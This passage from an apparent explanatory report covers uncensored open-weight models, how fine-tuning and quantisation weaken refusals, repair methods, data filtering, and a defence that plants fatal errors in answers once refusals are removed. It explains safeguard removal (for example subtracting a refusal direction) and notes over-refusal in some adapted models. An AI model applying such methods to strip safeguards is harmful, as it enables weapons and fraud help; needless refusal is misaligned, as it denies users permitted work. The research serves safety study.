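Lin and colleagues got similar results with 55 different prompts. Models altered by retraining or editing answered 68 to 78 per cent of them, while the original models answered 13 to 21 per cent. A program counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases, so nonsense would have counted too. But other AI models rated the altered models' replies as much more harmful than the originals', so nonsense is unlikely to explain the difference.

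### Why deleting an original removes little

A compressed copy of an altered model keeps the alteration. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68.1 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 71.9 per cent for the models they came from. The copies also work without the original, so if Hugging Face deletes it, they remain usable on other accounts, in Ollama's separate registry and on users' own disks.

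10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies on Hugging Face for each original, but popular models have many more. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, so deleting an obscure one might remove the only public version.

Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public, and the other two made 936 and 364. Because the copying is so concentrated, 10a Labs expects action against redistributors to have more effect than action against producers, the people who alter the models. Only 24 per cent of producers also redistribute models.

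10a Labs also estimates what share of each redistributor's models is uncensored, but at least one estimate contradicts its own data. It gives 6 per cent for the account with 364 uncensored copies, but also reports that the account has more than 26,000 models, which would make the share about 1.4 per cent.

The account with 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that these copies still exist elsewhere but doesn't report looking for them. Other accounts probably have versions of the popular ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether the models became harder to find, although this was a rare chance to study the loss of a major redistributor.

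Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other hosting platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Even if every altered copy disappeared, anyone could alter the developer's original model again, and since late 2025 that has taken much less skill.

Companies also use uncensored models. Venice.ai paid the creator of Dolphin to make one, and other accounts made 73 copies of it. Venice.ai also rents out access to uncensored models alongside ordinary ones. Such services still seemed unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter.

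### Applications and crime

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use an uncensored model, select one by default or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16 per cent each. Thirty per cent of the applications use or recommend a Dolphin model, largely because Ollama users can install these models with one command.

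People were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the growth to improvements in Ollama's registry, and 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions. But 10a Labs didn't compare these applications with those built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast.

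It classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless, not even a program that summarises documents. The malicious group included software for hacking and fraud, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic story. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and all nine dedicated malware generators were classed as malicious, at least 145 applications of other kinds must have been too.

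Lin and colleagues had people do a similar review and got a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged that most of these had harmless purposes and that 14, or 6 per cent, were malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler, and none was for hacking. The study was smaller and used a different search, so it doesn't prove 10a Labs wrong, but it suggests that the 25 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition and on who applies it.

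Most of the applications probably have few users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, less than a tenth as many as llama.cpp. A malware generator that 10a Labs describes had 25 stars, although a criminal might well use a tool without starring it.

Commercial websites give a better view of actual use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models and classed 43 as malicious. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study counts adult role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, even though much of it is legal, so its title and headline totals make the hacking it found seem more common than it was.

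Muah.AI, an erotic role-play site that ran on Dolphin models, reportedly hosted characters for scenes of child sexual abuse. The site had begun removing them, but some users wrote new ones to get around its rules. It had more than 14,000 active users. Researchers found 183 accounts whose users said they had paid for a subscription, though the site may have had more subscribers.

Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, of which 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build free alternatives to the criminal chatbots on sale. The listings are good evidence that criminals are interested in uncensored models, but they don't show whether anyone bought the advertised products or whether the products worked. Some were also advertised as using GPT-J, an older model that didn't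 need altering.

The same problem affects the study's most striking figure, over 19 million downloads of a single model. That model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered base model that Mistral released without safety training. At least seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are developers' own releases, and these seven account for about 40 per cent of all downloads in the study. The list also includes r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained to answer questions censored in China.

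These studies count files, applications and advertisements, and show that many altered models will answer harmful requests, but none measures how much crime uncensored models have caused. Sokhansanj cites researchers who developed ransomware with the help of an uncensored model, but that was a demonstration. Estimating the harm would also require knowing what offenders would have done without these models. A scammer who writes phishing messages with an uncensored model might otherwise have written them by hand or tricked a hosted chatbot into helping. The model could still increase the harm by letting the scammer send more messages or write convincingly in a language they don't speak.

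Since nobody logs what people do with local models, the best evidence would probably come from seized computers and court cases, which none of these studies examined.

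## How ordinary adaptation changes safety behaviour by accident

A model can also stop refusing some harmful requests without anyone intending it. Someone who fine-tunes a model on medical questions, or compresses it to fit a graphics card, changes the weights that hold its safety training. Some models then answer many more harmful requests, others hardly change, and a few refuse more than before.

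### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure the problem, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca. They then sent it 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's rules forbid, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of replies scoring 5 from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

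Deliberate training did much more damage. Ten harmful examples were enough to take the Llama model to 50 per cent.

The loss function helps explain the accidental effect. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example replies, and in a harmless dataset nearly every reply answers the request. The loss doesn't penalise changes in how the model treats requests that aren't in the data. According to research summarised in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a small shift towards opening with an answer could be enough to cause the effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model either forgets its safety training or trades it for helpfulness, but their experiments couldn't show which.

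The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on the direction in which it changes the weights, and not only on the size of the change. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested this on Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. After harmless fine-tuning, the share of its Korean replies to harmful requests that were flagged by a safety classifier rose by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes to the weights, of the same size as the fine-tuning change, each moved that share by 0.3 points, one up and one down.

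Researchers still disagree about where in the weights safety training sits. Some find it concentrated in a small set of directions, which a careful trainer could leave alone, while others find that it can't be separated from ordinary ability. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting changes to the weights isn't enough anyway. Leaving out a scaling factor, they approximate the change in one layer's output as:

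change in output ≈ old weights × change in input + change in weights × old input

A layer whose own weights stay fixed can still produce a different output for the same prompt, but only if changes to the weights of earlier layers have altered its input. Small changes can therefore build up through a network, or get around a limit placed on a few layers. This effect doesn't explain how a model could drift while all its weights stay the same.

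### How much depends on the model and the task

Later work confirmed the 2023 finding on many open models, but found far more variation than two models could show. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass through each. The table gives each model's original refusal rate, averaged over seven tests of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

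| Model | Refused before (%) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on maths did little harm to any of the models, perhaps because worked sums are so unlike answers to dangerous requests. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's figure from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a 64-point drop.

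A user who relies on one test can easily miss the damage. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one standard set, HarmBench, but only 22.1 per cent of those in another, AdvBench.

General tests can also miss failures that matter for a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, it refused 8.3 per cent of prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, and afterwards it refused none. The share of its replies that justified a decision by a trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. These percentages fit a test with as few as 24 prompts, which would mean a loss of only two refusals. The rise in biased justifications is the stronger result, though the model often gave them before fine-tuning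 too.

Shorter training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. When Nikkumbh and colleagues halved the number of passes through the data, the rise in flagged Korean answers was larger (21.0 points), and when they doubled it, the rise was smaller (11.3). They ran each setting only once, so this isn't a reason to train for longer. Qi and colleagues found that large training steps and small batches generally did more damage, so hobbyists have reason to be careful with both.

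### Models people have published

Researchers made all of those models for their experiments, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They picked four popular, recent text models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which had about 2,700 tagged adaptations. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the data and any safety concerns, and the researchers chose by hand from the best-documented models. For the main test they kept eight adaptations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

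They ran 15 public tests and converted the results to scores out of 100, where higher is better. Before any repair, the Llama group averaged 4.9 points below Meta's instruction-tuned original on safety and 4.8 points below it on refusing to help with cyberattacks.

Those averages reflect more than accidental changes, because the eight models include Meta's own base model, which had not been through instruction tuning, and a model that someone had altered to stop refusing. Without these two, the average losses shrink to 3.3 points on safety and 0.8 on cyberattacks. Aegis-SFT-DPO lost 14.2 points on safety, while Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2.

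As a group, the adapted Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher on safety than the original. The difference was 1.8 points without hh_harmful, a model whose name suggests it was deliberately trained on harmful examples. The adapted models' main fault was needless refusal. They accepted 26.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 46.4 per cent for the original.

Even the corrected figures are uncertain. The altered Llama model lost only 1.9 points on safety, although altered models in other studies answered most harmful requests. Either this alteration had little effect or the tests are poor at detecting missing refusals. Three AI judges marked each reply, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent.

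Han and Takahashi acknowledge that choosing well-documented models makes their sample unrepresentative. People who write full model cards may also train more carefully, so the study can't measure what share of the models on Hugging Face have lost refusals. It does show that published fine-tunes can become either more likely or less likely to refuse.

Published medical models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was safer than the model it was adapted from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

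### How grading errors can look like a change in the model

Nearly all these studies use software to grade replies, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. A grader that makes mistakes can still give a fair comparison if it makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes a model's style, and the grader may misjudge replies in the new style more often.

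*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that harmless training affects safety differently from one language to another. Nikkumbh and colleagues later fine-tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless examples, split equally between English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training three times. They tested it with 291 harmful requests in each language. The classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2 per cent of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. There was no clear change in English. The Korean rise was just as large when the training data contained no Korean, so a developer who tested only in English, or only in the training languages, could miss it.

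Three native speakers from outside the team also read Korean answers without being told which model had written them. Each found a real rise in harm, of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. The classifier measured a rise of 14.1 points for the same training run, so it overstated a real increase. One author also read two separate sets of answers and found a rise in each, but both rises were small enough to be chance.

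That author's marks on answers to a random set of prompts show how the overstatement can arise. Of the answers the author considered safe, the classifier flagged one of 97 from the original model and six of 89 from the fine-tuned model. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are harmful both before and after training, and the classifier catches them all. If it also flags 1 per cent of safe answers before training and 7 per cent afterwards, the share of all answers it flags rises from about 6 to about 12 per cent, even though the model is no more harmful.

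A user can check for such errors by giving the same grader the model's answers to harmless requests. On Tiny Aya, the flag rate for these answers rose by 5.5 points in Korean and 7.5 points in Chinese. The rate for harmful requests in Chinese rose by only 4.4 points, and nobody read the Chinese answers, so grader errors could explain that entire rise. The check is rough because the harmless prompts were written to sound dangerous, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them.

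Results on a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, were less clear. The share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 per cent, but only two of four human readers found a rise.

Graders can also miss harm. In Kaya's study of quantised models, an AI judge found harmful content in 21.1 per cent of one model's replies, while Kaya, the only human labeller, put the figure at 38.3 per cent. Many replies began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then hit the length limit. The judge tended to count these as safe, while Kaya counted them as harmful.

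### What quantisation does to refusals

Quantisation also changes every weight slightly. Kaya compared compressed copies of three models with their originals in two kinds of test. In one, Kaya prefilled the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. In the other, the model received prompts designed to trick it into answering, with none of the reply prefilled.

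Two of the three models changed at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued more of the harmful replies, while the tricks worked less often on Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. The table gives each affected model's change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, on the test where that model changed.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled replies | Llama-3.2-3B, trick prompts |
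|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLX 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MLX 4-bit (default) | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The changes for the 8-bit and Q4_K_M files are small enough to be due to chance. The default 4-bit format of MLX, Apple's software for running models, affected both models. The Llama version refused more of the tricks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm.

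Kaya then investigated why formats of similar size behave so differently. Shuffled or random rounding errors moved the models in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated change, and doubling the error made the change larger. Refusals therefore depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which nobody can predict from the number of bits.

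Perplexity checks can miss the change too. With half the real rounding error, the Llama model predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but its rate of complying with trick prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

The evidence so far is reassuring for Q4_K_M, the most common format on home computers. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which no Q4_K_M file changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points, while GGUF files at 2 or 3 bits and AWQ and GPTQ files changed it by up to 57 points. But Kaya's own Q4_K_M files still changed the verdict on individual replies, in both directions, for 15.8 per cent of prompts with Qwen and 11.5 per cent with Llama. Kaya didn't test files made with an importance matrix, which llama.cpp's documentation recommends.

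Compressing the key-value cache is a separate risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found no setting that was safe for every model. A Qwen model's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, Mistral-7B's began to fail at 4, and those of Llama and Gemma models did not fail until 2. The Qwen model's pass rate on tests of following ordinary instructions also fell from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent, so its user would probably notice that something was wrong.

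Hobbyists often fine-tune a model, merge the adapter into it and then convert the result to GGUF. None of these studies measured that combination. Nikkumbh and colleagues came closest by loading models in NF4, the 4-bit format that QLoRA uses. Using NF4 raised the share of flagged answers by about 2.9 percentage points for both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

### Repairs and what they cost

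#### Adding refusals to the training data

Someone who still has the training data can add examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful replies fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still well above the original model's 5.5 per cent. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better.

Nikkumbh and colleagues got a larger benefit from fewer examples by using the original model's own refusals. They collected 47 refusals and put five copies of each into the training data. In two training runs, the share of flagged Korean answers fell to 6.2 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 18.9 per cent without the refusals. Training took about 9 per cent longer in the one run they timed for comparison. The model also refused more harmless English requests, about 15 per cent compared with 9.6 per cent for the original and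 6 per cent for the ordinary fine-tune. No person read these answers, and the classifier may be biased towards explicit refusals, so the real benefit could be smaller.

They also tried SafeGrad, which adjusts each training step where it conflicts with the refusal examples. It left 8.2 and 9.6 per cent of Korean answers flagged in the same two runs. The model refused fewer harmless requests than it did when refusals were mixed into the training data, but training took about 14 per cent longer.

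#### Moving the weights back

A user without the training data can partly undo a fine-tune by keeping only a fraction of its task vector, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. In one Tiny Aya run, flagged Korean answers rose by 14.1 points with the full task vector, 5.5 with half and 3.8 with a quarter. This fine-tune had made the model slightly worse at the task it was meant to improve, so the experiment can't show how much useful training would be lost by keeping a smaller fraction.

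Seth and colleagues instead added a safety task vector, the difference in weights between a model and a copy with extra safety training. They tested this on a Llama-3.2-3B model whose refusal rate on HarmBench had fallen from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 8,000 medical consultations. Adding the vector at a fifth of its full strength took 2.9 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0 per cent, with medical accuracy almost unchanged at 50.0 per cent. SafeMerge, which sets how much to restore in each layer, did equally well on HarmBench and better on AdvBench.

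Adding too much of the vector can ruin a model. In a separate run, the full vector cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The method also requires someone to first make a compatible copy of the model with extra safety training.

Heavier retraining can push a model's refusal rate above its original level. Code training had cut the Llama model's rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent, and one method then raised it to 99.1. Seth and colleagues caution that this average doesn't separate sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones, so 99.1 per cent may not be an improvement on 78.1.

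#### Patching a finished model

Han and Takahashi's patch needs neither the training data nor a specially trained copy. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, average its internal numbers for each group and take the difference as a direction, *v*. The patch then strengthens whatever each chosen weight matrix writes in that direction:

W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

Setting λ to 0.2 increases the part of the output along *v* by a fifth, while setting it to −1 removes that part entirely, which is one way people remove refusals on purpose. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one data-centre graphics card, and people can apply the same patch to other models made from the same original.

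The table compares this patch with two earlier ones, SafetyLock and RESTA, on the eight Llama models. The first row gives average scores before patching, and the other rows give the change in points.

| | Safety | Refusing cyberattack help | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before patching | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
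| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Han and Takahashi's patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock's gains came with many more needless refusals. The new patch looks better, but Han and Takahashi built it with prompts from the same tests they used to score it, which may have favoured it over the other two. With one judge instead of three, its safety gain could even become a loss. General ability was so low to begin with that the last column is not very informative.

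The patch had worse side effects on larger models. On four adaptations of Qwen3.5-27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. Three of the eight small Llama models also scored worse overall with the patch, so a user needs to test the patched model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

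## What developers, hosting sites and lawmakers can still do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as downloadable weights that August. People were soon downloading it over 3 million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

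Once a model is released, the developer also loses the power to monitor use and ban accounts. The developer can still supply a filter for harmful replies, but users can switch it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a fix helps only those who choose to install it. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They conclude that most of the work must be done before release, or afterwards by the sites and people who pass models on.

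### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned. A developer can also keep the model from learning that information by removing text about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge.

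Checking every document carefully would take too much computing power, so they designed a filter with two stages. A program first searches for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and clears documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total. A small classifier then checks the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model. For most of the training, they used a stricter filter that removed every document with two or more blocklisted words.

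Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data, and saw no loss of ability outside biology from filtering. They then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

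Filtering also kept working after ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia text, the models' WMDP-Bio scores didn't rise, whereas a safeguard added after training soon stopped working. A hobbyist who accidentally weakens a filtered model's refusals therefore doesn't restore the missing knowledge.

A determined attacker could still do so. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP tests and data cost over $200,000 to make. But only one attacker would have to spend that money, because a skilled team can upload an altered model for everyone else to run, as Tse and colleagues point out.

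A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. It did well on questions about the biology missing from its training data when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with a search tool could read the same passage without a model, so the model might add little.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as toxicity. They don't know whether it can separate attacking computers from defending them, since both draw on the same knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. A filtered model without refusals would therefore probably still write erotic fiction and phishing messages. This partly answers Hartford's complaint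 about refusals, because a developer could guard against the worst uses without making the model refuse a novelist.

Removing only some of the text may achieve little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that attackers could reverse the effects of filtering with fairly few resources. Protein language models process protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so this result may not apply to chat models.

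In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and regularly interrupted the training to push it away from predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make the model's predictions as good as an unfiltered model's. A broad filter could also hinder legitimate use, because someone who wanted the model for medical work would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

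### Protecting the weights

Developers have also tried to train safeguards that survive later changes to the weights, for example by simulating an attack during training and correcting the model when the attack succeeds. Several of these tamper-resistance methods have since failed when researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it too burdensome for most people.

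Developers can also try to give an attacker false information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then mixed these into the training data. This worked no better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from these papers to guess well on a multiple-choice test.

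In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) had more success with a defence that gives false answers only after an attack. The model refuses dangerous requests as usual. If someone removes its refusals, it answers fluently, but many of its answers on chemical and biological weapons contain a mistake that would make the procedure fail. The attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and testing them would take time and materials.

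Training can make a model behave in a chosen way once its refusals are removed. Russinovich, who works on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, showed this by training Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase only when its refusals had been removed. The model wrote the phrase in 0.55 per cent of replies before the removal and 99.98 per cent afterwards.

The table shows how often an AI judge found a fatal mistake in answers to dangerous requests after Russinovich had removed each model's refusals.

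| Model | Without the defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7 | 65 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 20 |

The defence failed on Qwen3.5-9B, for which Russinovich had required at least 40 per cent. Its effect on gpt-oss-20b was smaller than the final figure, because that model already got nearly half the answers wrong without it.

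Someone who collects many answers to one request can sometimes piece together a correct one. In a test with 24 requests per model, this worked for 8 per cent of requests with Qwen3-14B and 63 per cent with Qwen3.5-27B. The defence also does nothing against prompts that trick a model into answering while its refusals are intact. It fails if an undefended version is public, so it can't protect any model that people have already downloaded.

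Wrong instructions for handling dangerous chemicals can also hurt someone. Russinovich says developers would need closer control over the false content before they could use the method safely. Lawful users might also receive these mistakes without warning, such as a chemist who had removed a model's refusals because they blocked legitimate questions.

### Testing the worst version

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further on biology and on hacking challenges.

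OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already rated below "High" on its own scale of danger. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests but lower on the rest, and did worse at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either field.

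Wallace and colleagues also asked what gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download. This is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss that they had altered through hostile training. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, these versions scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. The real difference was probably smaller, because they hadn't given the rival models the same training.

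Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release a single model, since withholding a model that people can easily replace prevents little harm. It works less well for a long series of releases. If ten developers each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, but the total has risen by 40 points. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the combined change from time to time, as well as the change from the latest release.

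The choice of comparison matters too, because a hosted model may be just as capable as a new open one, but its owner can watch for misuse and withdraw it. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with both hosted and open models. They also used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get from the hosted model by tricking it.

Few developers publish tests like these. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. The tests are also expensive, and they leave the company to judge its own product. They can't account for better training methods or tools that appear after the weights are public.

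### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a small group access first and decide later whether to release the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions. More people then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete.

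Giving a limited group access to a model before releasing its weights publicly gives security teams time to find and fix weaknesses that the model could help others exploit. It also lets the developer reconsider the release after seeing how people use the model. This protection is temporary, and it ends early if anyone in the first group passes on the weights, as quickly happened with LLaMA. Z.AI's partners tested the model "in controlled settings", which is safer than sending each partner a copy.

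### What a hosting site can do

Tse and colleagues describe hosting sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope as the places "where oversight actually happens". A host can remove a model, restrict who downloads it, or label it so people know what they are getting.

A host has to find models that break its rules before it can remove them. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to do this. Searching names and descriptions works only if uploaders are honest, and testing every file would take enormous computing power.

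A hosting site could focus on the three accounts that uploaded about half of the compressed copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs calls this kind of redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply.

But closing these accounts would also remove the ordinary models they convert. Closing one of the three would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one. 10a Labs estimates that 80 per cent of the largest account's models are uncensored, so closing that account would still remove roughly 700 ordinary models. The number could be much higher, because at least one of 10a Labs' other estimates of the uncensored share was far too high.

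A hosting site could delete only the uncensored models, which would spare people who want ordinary ones but still affect novelists and security testers who use uncensored models lawfully. 10a Labs acknowledges that changes at the hosting stage would affect both hobbyists and companies, whatever their intentions.

Redistributors are also easy to replace, as TheBloke was in 2024, because conversion is quick and the software is free. Three accounts dominate because they have automated a tedious job, and others could do the same if a host closed those accounts.

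People can also get models from ModelScope, private collections and direct downloads, which the 10a Labs study didn't cover. The study found 110 applications that mention connecting uncensored models to Telegram, where people can chat with them without downloading anything. Removing models would probably most affect casual users who take whatever their program offers. Only 14 per cent of the applications 10a Labs found mention direct downloads from Hugging Face, about a third as many as mention Ollama, so decisions about Ollama's registry could matter more than deletions on Hugging Face, the larger site.

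Restricting downloads, often called gating, requires people to register, accept conditions or wait for approval. WMDP restricts its collection of biology papers this way, and researchers have to apply for access. Gating gives the host a record of who received a file and may deter people who are only curious, but it can't stop an approved user from uploading a copy somewhere else.

Clear labels help people avoid altered models they don't want. Without one, someone choosing between a dozen copies of Qwen may not realise that one has had its refusals removed. Honest uploaders often label their models already. Casper and colleagues describe research tools that work out a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a host identify an unlabelled copy. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such tools with some effort.

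The more lawmakers rely on hosting sites, the more power they give the owner of the largest one. In their study of llama.cpp, Lee, Li and Widder cite an argument that these sites could be fair places to apply regulation if outside experts helped them analyse models. Outside help would also make it harder for an owner to remove competitors' models in the name of safety. That protection matters more now that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

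### What a licence can forbid

A developer can use the licence to ban certain uses, such as fraud or weapons work. This gives it a legal claim against anyone who breaks the terms, but it has to find that person first, and a model running on someone's own computer sends no usage data back to the developer. A business with lawyers and customers has good reason to comply, but a scammer who is already breaking the law is unlikely to worry about a licence.

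The terms also get lost as people adapt models. Tse and colleagues write that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over to the versions others upload, which fits the mismatched licences that Laufer and colleagues found. Many popular local models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, have no such terms.

### When the EU treats a hobbyist as a developer

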